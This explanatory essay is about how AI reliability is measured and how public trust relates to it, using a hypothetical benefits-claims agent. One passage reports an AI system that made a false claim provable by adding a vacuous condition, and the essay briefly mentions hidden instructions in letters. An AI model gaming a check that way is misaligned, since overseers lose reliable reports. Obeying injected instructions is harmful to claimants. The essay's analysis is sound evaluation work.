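The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons whose patients had not yet had a particular complication, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). With 3,000 clean claims, the vendor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. To be equally confident that it is below one in a million, the vendor would need three million clean claims.

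A few errors weaken the result but do not make it useless.

| Errors in 3,000 claims | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 630 |
| 3 | 1 in 390 |
| 6 | 1 in 250 |

A pass mark of zero errors would often reject good agents. An agent that fails on one claim in 10,000, ten times better than the target, still has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 3,000 claims. An agent that fails on one in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing. If a vendor tests 14 versions with that error rate, each on fresh claims, there is about an even chance that at least one will pass, so the office should ask how many versions the vendor tested.

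O'Reilly's *Case Summary* points out that the rule requires independent trials with a constant probability of failure. Repeated prompts are not independent. If a vendor runs 300 claims ten times each, it has 3,000 results, but if the agent always decides the same claim the same way, it has only 300 trials, enough to support a claim that the failure rate is at most one in 100.

The test claims must also resemble the real ones. Suppose delivery workers make up 10% of claimants, but none of the test claims come from them. The agent could fail on 12% of their claims, which would be 1.2% of all claims and 12 times the failure rate that the clean test seemed to support. Even if 300 of the 3,000 test claims came from delivery workers, a clean result would support only an upper limit of one in 100 on the failure rate for that group.

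Attackers break the assumptions completely, because they look for the rare input that random tests miss and can then send it every day.

### Failures too rare to wait for

Some systems have to be far more reliable than any test can show. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a requirement like those for aircraft controls: at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during ten hours of operation. A system that just met it would run for an average of ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

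Fixing each fault as it appears does not help enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on fewer than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement. Each remaining bug would cause failures more rarely than the one before, so finding the last would take about 340,000 years. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the widely used safety standard IEC 61508 recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate such reliability statistically. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* describes the levels that anyone can justify scientifically as "relatively modest".

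The benefits office is in a better position because testers can run its system much faster than it runs in use, a case Butler and Finelli treat as an exception. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing for the same requirement takes 1.3 years instead of a million. With enough rented computing, the vendor could run a month's claims through the benefits agent overnight.

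But someone has to work out the right answer to each test claim. If a caseworker needs ten minutes to decide a claim properly, 3,000 claims take 500 hours, and three million take 500,000 hours, or roughly 300 years of one person's work.

Accelerated testing makes better use of those hours. Manufacturers test a component under extra heat or vibration to make it fail sooner, and Pan and colleagues describe three equivalents for AI. Testers can run the system more often than its users would, give it more difficult inputs, or make its surroundings worse, for example by breaking its tools. They can also vary several conditions at once, which may reveal that the system can handle a blurry photograph or a slow database, but not both together.

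Suppose one pay slip in 1,000 is handwritten. A random test of 3,000 claims will contain about three of them. If the office instead collects 1,000 handwritten slips and the agent misreads 50, it has a 5% error rate on these slips. Across all claims, they cause an error in

1/1,000 × 5% = 1 claim in 20,000

or about one every two months. A random test would need 20,000 claims to turn up one such error on average.

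The last step works only because the office knows how common handwritten slips are. Nobody knows what share of next year's letters will contain hidden instructions, so an accelerated test with such letters can't show how often the agent will fail in daily use. It can still show whether the agent stops safely and whether anyone notices when it doesn't.

### Proofs for the software around the model

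A mathematical proof can cover more inputs than anyone could test. Proofs about large language models are mostly infeasible, and the certificates available for smaller models cover only small changes to one input. The ordinary software around the model is easier to reason about, but proofs about it used to take experts years.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a faster way to verify software. Anthropic and its partner Theorem had Claude prove security properties of 123 free software libraries. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any make it crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that Anthropic restated what each test checks as a mathematical property of the compiled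 program. Claude then wrote the proofs, and a separate program, Rocq, checked them. The work took a few weeks.

The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where the fuzz tests feed data into the libraries. They show that for any input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. If the benefits vendor used one of these libraries to open pay-slip photographs, the proofs would rule out a large class of attacks in which a specially made image takes over the program.

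The guarantee applies only to single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time, on a mathematical model of Linux and RISC-V chips. Claude also patched some bugs in the libraries, so a vendor would need the patched versions. Most servers use x86 chips, which are harder to model, but a separate project has started on them. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a checked proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux.

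Most importantly for the claimant, a program that never crashes can still produce wrong results. A library could turn 400 dollars into 40 on every pay slip and still satisfy all of these proofs.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes two ways a valid proof can mislead. First, the mathematical model may not match the real program. In one benchmark, researchers asked Claude to describe a particular piece of software formally, and it returned essentially a textbook description of the general method. Second, the proved statement may not be the one people wanted. A different AI system had to formalise the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). It added the condition that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false claim became provable.

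Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that experts are still necessary, but the examples are convincing. The 123-library project reduces both risks, because it proves properties of the compiled program itself and takes its requirements from tests already in use. Bugs can also be in software that a proof assumes is correct. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes fuzzed a verified compression program and found a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the language used for the proof.

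### Disengagements per mile

Field records show what happened in use, rather than what should happen according to tests and proofs, but they are harder to interpret than they look. Some of the best records are for self-driving cars. Companies testing them in California report miles driven and disengagements, in which a car leaves autonomous mode, usually because a person takes over. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements by four companies between December 2017 and November 2019. In the table, the ranges for the monthly trend are 95% intervals calculated from their results.

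| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% | −4% to +5% |

Waymo had the most disengagements, almost four times as many as Zoox, but its rate per mile was a seventh of Zoox's because it drove about 2.7 million miles and Zoox drove about 98,000. Engineers call the miles the exposure, meaning the amount of use during which a failure could have happened. A count that isn't divided by exposure mostly measures how much people used the system.

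Waymo's disengagement rate also seemed to be falling by about 2% a month, or 22% a year. If disengagements were scattered at random around the trend, the fall would be barely statistically significant. But the variance of Waymo's monthly counts was twice what random scatter would produce, perhaps because the company changed its routes or cars and bad months came in clusters. Correcting for this makes the uncertainty about 1.4 (√2) times as large, so the apparent improvement could easily be chance. Cruise and Pony AI still show a clear improvement after the same correction. Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo should have kept monitoring instead of reporting progress.

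Even an accurate disengagement rate may be a poor measure of safety. A cautious driver can take over when the car is driving safely, and a car can do something dangerous without anyone taking over. A company could therefore lower its rate by telling drivers to intervene less. Similarly, a benefits office that counted only successful appeals as errors could lower its error rate by making it harder to appeal.

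### Incident reports without a denominator

Public databases of AI incidents don't record how much the systems were used, so their counts can't be turned into incident rates. The crowdsourced AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six filters an incident must pass to enter such a database. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, keep a record and report it. The report must then reach the database and meet its criteria for relevance. If each filter let through half of the incidents that reached it, one in 64 would enter the database.

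The claimant whose pay slip the agent misread would probably drop out at the second filter, because her refusal letter doesn't have to mention AI. Dramatic harm to a well-resourced, vocal, English-speaking person is much more likely to be included.

Incident counts are especially unreliable for comparing companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, links OpenAI to more of them than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. Both companies have some of the most widely used AI products, so they would probably have high counts even if their products were unusually reliable. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) warns that its counts depend on who publishes, and that developers who are good at disclosing problems become more visible. It records each event once, however many victims it had, so a model fault that affected 500 benefits offices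 could count the same as one that affected a single office.

Researchers can correct for some of this. The public-health study divides incidents by the estimated use of each kind of system, adjusts for late reports, and uses search trends to separate changes in risk from changes in public attention. But nobody can adjust precisely for incidents that went unreported. If an office received 20 complaints about wrongly refused claims, and anywhere from 0 to 90% of such refusals went unreported, the true number is between 20 and 200.

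*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends collecting audit data and near-miss logs from organisations that use AI. A near miss is a failure that somebody caught in time. Aviation has a well-established system for reporting near misses confidentially. In the benefits office, every wrong recommendation that a caseworker corrects is a near miss, and the software could log it along with the total number of recommendations.

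Mandatory reporting can capture incidents that developers would not report voluntarily. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers hold much fuller data than public databases do, and that the reports required by new laws can include the chain of events and its root cause. Such reports are very useful for learning how systems fail. To calculate failure rates, a regulator would also have to ask how many tasks the system handled in the same period, which most providers should be able to supply easily.

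### Who judges the evidence

The developer usually knows the most about a system and has the most to gain from a favourable verdict. One way to use its knowledge without relying on its judgment is to require it to write out its whole argument, so that outsiders can look for weak steps. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A reliability case does the same for reliability.

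Outside reviews sometimes find weaknesses in a developer's risk report. The independent evaluator METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that deals with AI automating research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concludes, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Among other things, METR thought that a survey about use of the model provided little evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR was judging the report's argument, so the risk itself may still have been low. But someone who read only Anthropic's report might have taken the survey at face value.

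An outside auditor's access determines what they can find. An auditor who has only the vendor's summary can check whether its numbers support its conclusion. One who can run the agent can test it on claims the vendor has never seen, and one who can also read the logs can check whether the office uses the tested version. Claimants' records are private, so the office would have to remove names or have the auditor work on its premises.

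An auditor's independence depends largely on who chooses and pays them. Suppose an auditor has a 20% chance of passing a bad agent. A vendor that hires five such auditors separately and publishes only the best result has a 67% chance of getting a pass for that agent, even if every auditor is honest. An auditor who hopes for repeat business also has a reason to be lenient. It would be better for the office, or a ministry acting for many offices, to choose the auditor and publish the result whatever it is. The vendor could still pay for the audit through a fixed fee.

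The office needs to know exactly what a certification body has certified. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification of risks for AI audits, treats "performs correctly" and "fails safely" as separate audits with different methods. It also covers whether a measurement captures what it is meant to capture. A certificate for the vendor's quality management does not directly establish any of these. Before relying on any certificate, the office should ask for the test results behind it, and be suspicious if there are none.

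Insurers have a better incentive to be right, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. They also know how many policies they have sold, so they can calculate a rate of claims. But they have little history so far. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) builds an index of AI incidents partly from media-based data and finds that incidents have declined relative to use. It also warns that the media may lose interest in individual incidents as AI becomes routine, which could produce the same decline. Insurers also focus on the losses their policies cover. If benefit claimants are wrongly refused food money for 90 days and can't sue over it, their losses need not affect the premium.

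### A reliability case for the benefits office

A reliability case can be short. The one below follows the headings that Pan and colleagues use for self-driving cars, with invented results.

| Element | The office's case |
|---|---|
| Function | Recommend approval or refusal of claims for food aid; a caseworker decides |
| Envelope | English and Spanish pay slips from employers in the county; all other claims go straight to a caseworker |
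| Failures | Refusing an eligible person, approving an ineligible one, or opening records that the claim does not require |
| Test | Claims that the vendor had never seen: 6 wrongful refusals among 3,000 eligible people, 20 wrongful approvals among 2,000 ineligible ones, no improper access to records |
| Supported claim | With 95% confidence for each figure, the agent wrongly refuses fewer than 1 in 250 eligible people and wrongly approves fewer than 1 in 65 ineligible ones |
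| Monitoring | Each month, caseworkers recheck randomly chosen decisions that include 300 eligible people, whether or not anyone has appealed |
| Limits | The test included no hidden instructions and no outages |
| Expiry | After six months, or when the model, instructions, tools, form or eligibility rules change |

All the test figures describe the agent's recommendations before a caseworker sees them. The office should not assume that its caseworkers will catch the agent's remaining errors unless it has measured how often they do. It also has to address the listed limits in other ways, for example by blocking the agent from changing bank details.

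The monthly check would probably miss a doubling of the error rate. At the tested rate of one wrongful refusal in 500, caseworkers would find an average of 0.6 among 300 eligible people. If the office paused the agent whenever they found three or more, a false alarm would occur in about 2% of months. The check would have a 94% chance of catching a tenfold rise in the error rate within a month, but only a 12% chance of catching a doubling. If the office checked four times as many people and raised the limit to six, the chance of catching a doubling would be about 35%, with false alarms in about 4% of months. The office could instead add up results over several months, but it would then notice a problem later.

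## Reliability and public trust

Few claimants will read the office's reliability case, but they have to decide whether to believe a letter. Caseworkers have to decide many times a day whether to believe a recommendation. Trust is a willingness to depend on something or someone despite the risk of being let down, while trustworthiness is a property of the system and the people who run it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's 2002 Reith Lectures on trust, describes trustworthy people as competent, honest and reliable. An agent can be competent and reliable, but honesty depends on the vendor and the office.

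O'Neill thinks people should trust what is trustworthy and distrust what isn't, and that they need usable evidence to tell the two apart. She thinks more trust is the wrong aim, since someone who trusts everybody gets cheated.

Lee and See apply a similar idea to machines in *Trust in Automation* (2004). They distinguish trust from reliance, meaning how people actually use a machine, and call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. People who trust a machine too much misuse it, while people who trust it too little leave a good one unused.

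Trust has to match reliability case by case. Suppose the agent gets 900 of 1,000 recommendations right, and a caseworker accepts 900 of them at random. Her acceptance rate equals the agent's accuracy, but on average she accepts 90 of the 100 errors and rejects 90 good recommendations. A colleague who has learned that the agent is less reliable on delivery workers' statements also accepts 900, but only 20 of them are errors. Lee and See call this specificity, which means trust in particular functions or situations rather than in the whole machine.

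### What the surveys measure

Pollsters ask about trust in AI's answers, in the companies that develop it, and in the governments that use and regulate it. YouGov (2026) and AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) report on Americans' trust in AI's answers. AP-NORC is a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Anthropic (2026) asked about trust in companies and other institutions. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) covers trust in governments that use AI, and Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) covers trust in governments to regulate it. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports on a second AP-NORC poll, which asked about political parties.

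| Trust in | Question, shortened | Result | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | How much do you trust AI to provide accurate information? | 47% a great deal or a fair amount, 45% not much or not at all | YouGov: 1,099 US adult citizens, March–April 2026 |
| Answers | How much do you trust information about the government from an AI chatbot? | 7% a great deal or quite a bit, 71% only a little or not at all | AP-NORC: 1,036 US adults, July–August 2026 |
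| Companies | Whom do you trust to decide how AI is developed and used? | AI companies 15%, federal government 20%, independent experts 43% | Anthropic: 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, November–December 2025 |
| Governments as users | How confident are you that agencies using AI will achieve each of six good outcomes? | 35% confident of none, 22% of five or six | OECD: average of member countries, 2025 |
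| Governments as regulators | Do you trust your own government to regulate AI responsibly? | United States 31%, global average 54%, Singapore 81% | Stanford HAI: international comparison, published 2026 |
| Political parties | Which party do you trust to do a better job of handling AI? | 39% neither, 23% Democrats, 21% Republicans | Labow: 2,140 US adults, September 2026 |

The first two rows show how much the wording matters. AP-NORC offered a middle answer, "a moderate amount", which 22% chose. Including them raises the 7% to 29%, still far below YouGov's 47%. The remaining gap probably comes mostly from the topic, since information about the government is only one kind of information. A headline such as "more than half of people globally are unwilling to trust AI", from Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025), should therefore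 be quoted with the survey question. That study covered over 48,000 people in 47 countries, but its fieldwork ended in January 2025, before most current AI products existed.

The OECD's six outcomes include lower costs, which 42% of people expected, and fair treatment, which 35% expected, but not correct decisions. In a 2024 OECD survey that came closer to the benefits office's situation, 44% were confident that governments would use AI to assess benefits applications only when it was safe and trustworthy.

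Unreliability was the most common concern among the regular AI users interviewed for Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, at 26.7%, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3%. In December 2025, a version of Claude asked 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries whether AI could develop in ways that went against their vision or values. Other Claude-based programs sorted the answers, and one person could have several concerns.

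In a separate analysis of the same interviews, 37% of people described unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions, and about four in five of them had seen it themselves. Nearly half of the lawyers had seen it, yet lawyers also reported the highest rate of better decisions thanks to AI. All the participants had found Claude useful enough to keep using it, so the interviews presumably left out people who had given up on AI because of its errors. Unreliability was the most common concern, but worry about jobs and the economy was the best predictor of a person's overall view of AI.

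### From reliability to trust to benefits

A common argument is that reliable AI systems earn trust, trust brings adoption, and adoption brings benefits, so governments should try to raise trust in AI. The OECD describes a similar "virtuous cycle", in which better governance makes public-sector AI more trustworthy, more trustworthy AI improves results for people, and better results strengthen trust.

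The first step has some support. In Anthropic's survey of the general public, people were more willing to have AI involved in a task at work if they thought AI was good at that task. But people's opinion of how good AI is depends on more than its performance. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, the share of Democrats who were confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% in late 2024 to 44% in August 2026, while among Republicans it rose from 45% to 56%. Both groups had access to the same products, so the products' reliability can't explain both changes. The change of president in January 2025 is a more likely cause, especially since AP-NORC found the same switch between the parties in trust in federal agencies.

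Trust in regulators seems to work similarly. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* finds that people with a more favorable opinion of one of these powers are more likely to trust it to regulate AI.

Experience with AI doesn't necessarily correct these impressions. The Rutgers researchers asked 5,154 US adults to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Daily users got 49% right and the average person 48%, about what guessing would achieve, although 82% of daily users said they understood the basics. The sample came from an opt-in online panel, so these figures are less certain than those from a random sample. A claimant has even less information to judge by. Her letter may not mention AI, and if the office pays her, she can't tell whether the agent was right or a caseworker corrected it.

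The evidence for the second step, from trust to adoption, is weaker. In the Rutgers surveys, the share of adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% to 72% in under two years while overall confidence stayed at 46%. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also describes rising use and low trust. People use tools they don't fully trust because they find them convenient or have no choice. Nearly a third of employed adults told the Rutgers team that their job required AI, and a benefits claimant can't choose a different benefits office.

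People may also rely on an answer without much general trust in AI. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that more than a quarter of Americans had acted on an AI answer without checking it in the past week. The figure doesn't separate reasonable uses, such as following a recipe, from reckless ones, such as choosing a drug dose. Only 12% of the adults in Labow's report had used or planned to use AI to find out how to vote. That caution seems justified, since chatbots have performed unevenly in tests of such answers.

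The third step fails if people rely on a system more than its reliability warrants. Suppose caseworkers without an agent wrongly refuse 10 of every 1,000 eligible people, and the agent alone would wrongly refuse 30. If caseworkers check the agent's refusals carefully and catch 25 of the errors, five people are wrongly refused, half as many as without the agent. If they come to trust the agent and catch only five errors, 25 people are wrongly refused, more than without the agent, even though the agent is equally reliable in both cases. The Dutch tax authority relied too much on an algorithm in the childcare benefits scandal. The OECD reports that the government wrongly accused 26,000 families of fraud.

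The OECD's evidence for its virtuous cycle is also weaker than it sounds. In its survey, people who expected their government to regulate new technologies well were much more optimistic about government use of AI. But people who are generally trusting would answer both questions positively, however good or bad the regulation was. The pattern across countries is unclear. In Norway, for example, more than 40% of people expected none of the six good outcomes. The OECD itself accepts that people may see more risks in government AI as they learn more about it.

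Governments should aim to make AI systems trustworthy and to help people judge how far to trust them. If an AI agent that handles benefits claims is worse than the public believes, a good rule will lower trust in it. Raising trust makes sense when a system is better than people think and they lose something by avoiding it.

### How people react to errors and explanations

Early research focused on this second problem. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people choose between a statistical model and a human to forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. In a 2018 follow-up, people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts slightly.

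Unlike those models, which produced only numbers, language models also produce fluent reasons, and recent experiments have focused more on people who accept wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people questions with known answers, along with a model's responses. People relied more on responses that included an explanation, whether the response was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers if the response cited sources or if the explanation contradicted itself.

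Inconsistency is therefore a useful warning to the reader. If a vendor trained its agent to write smoother explanations without making its decisions more accurate, readers would no longer have this warning of the agent's errors.

In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated language models' accuracy when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people judged its answers more accurately. This depends on the model's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy, which is often not the case for agents on long tasks.

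A general warning is easier to add, but it may reduce reliance on good advice as well as bad. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Bo, Wan and Anderson tested three ways to make people more careful with a language model's advice, including a disclaimer and highlighting of uncertain passages. The 400 participants answered logic and estimation questions, saw the model's advice and then answered again. All three methods reduced over-reliance, but participants generally did not get better at deciding when to follow the advice.

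To see how both can be true, suppose a caseworker used to accept all 1,000 recommendations, including 100 errors. After reading a warning, she rejects 30% of them at random. She now accepts only 70 errors, but she also rejects 270 good recommendations.

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, had people bet on whether an AI system's answers were right. A few confident but wrong answers were enough to damage trust, which then took a long time to recover.

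Slow recovery of trust is a mistake if the vendor has fixed the fault, but a caseworker can't tell from her own experience whether it has. If she sees 50 correct recommendations in a row after an update, she can conclude from the rule of three only that the error rate is probably below 6%. The office should use its pooled records to give caseworkers current error rates for each kind of claim, and restart the count after every update.

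### Whether labels follow reliability

People can't study the error rates of every system that affects them, so they might rely on a certificate instead. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 302 people in which a label raised trust in AI and willingness to use it, whether the stakes were low or high. The survey described hypothetical uses, so it could not show whether labelled systems were more reliable, but it suggests that a label can raise trust before anyone has checked the basis for it.

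An older example shows how badly certification can fail. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), Benjamin Edelman compared websites with the well-known TRUSTe privacy seal to those without it. The certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. The certifier did little checking, and the seal was most useful to sites that had trouble earning trust in other ways.

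How much a label should change someone's mind depends mostly on how many bad systems get it. Suppose 80% of benefits agents are good, and a certifier passes 90% of the good ones. If it also passes 80% of the bad ones, the chance that a certified agent is good is

0.8 × 0.9 ÷ (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 82%

which is hardly better than the 80% for an agent picked at random. If it passes only 10% of the bad ones, the chance is 97%. The two labels could look identical to a claimant and raise her trust by the same amount.

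People might trust outside audits more than a company's own statements. Americans in Anthropic's survey trusted independent experts almost three times as often as AI companies, and 29% put independent watchdogs with real power among their top three ways to make AI serve humanity. But those questions were about who should make decisions and what should happen, so they don't measure how audits affect trust. An audit that a vendor has chosen and paid for could reassure people just as much as a strict one. Certifiers and auditors should therefore publish their failure rates as well as their passes, because people learn little from a pass if the certifier has never failed anyone.

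### Admitting failures or hiding them

Openness about failures could plausibly damage trust. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Reimann report 13 experiments in which people trusted others less for disclosing that they had used AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or required. If admitting to ordinary use reduces trust, admitting to errors probably reduces it more. Companies that disclose more also look worse in incident counts. In the benefits office, eligible people who read about a wrongful refusal might not apply, even if the agent makes fewer mistakes than the caseworkers did.

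The same experiments also support the opposite argument, because trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI than when people disclosed it themselves. *Promises and Lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) reports a similar result from an experiment in which people played a game for money. Trust recovered when a partner who had behaved badly then behaved well for several rounds. If the partner had also lied, trust never fully recovered, even after an apology.

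Some evidence from outside the laboratory comes from the University of Michigan's health system, which began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010) found that new legal claims then fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits, although hospitals tend to fear that such openness will bring many more lawsuits. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the policy may not explain the whole drop, and legal claims are only an indirect sign of distrust.

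Concealment can nevertheless pay for the organisation that does it. Suppose disclosure costs a vendor D in lost trust, exposure by someone else costs E, and the chance of exposure is q. The vendor loses less by hiding the failure if

q × E < D

If exposure does three times as much harm to an organization as disclosure, the organization loses less on average by hiding an error whenever the chance of exposure is below one in three. The chance is far lower for a misread pay slip that nobody appeals. Voluntary disclosure will therefore be rarest for the small, repeated errors that outsiders are least likely to discover, which is a good reason to require disclosure by law.

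The public's interest differs from the vendor's. Claimants who trust an agent only because they don't know its error rate lose nothing by learning it and trusting the agent less. The main danger is that they overreact to a single vivid case, so the office should report wrongful refusals as a rate, next to the rate for caseworkers working without the agent.

O'Neill warned in the Reith Lectures that publishing more information does not by itself create trust, and that deception does more damage than secrecy. Much depends on whether people can act on the information they receive. Rutgers found that 76% of Americans want companies to disclose when AI makes decisions about customers, but a line saying "we used AI" would not help the woman whose hours were cut. If her letter said that the office counted her 400 dollars as one week's pay, she could see the mistake and call.
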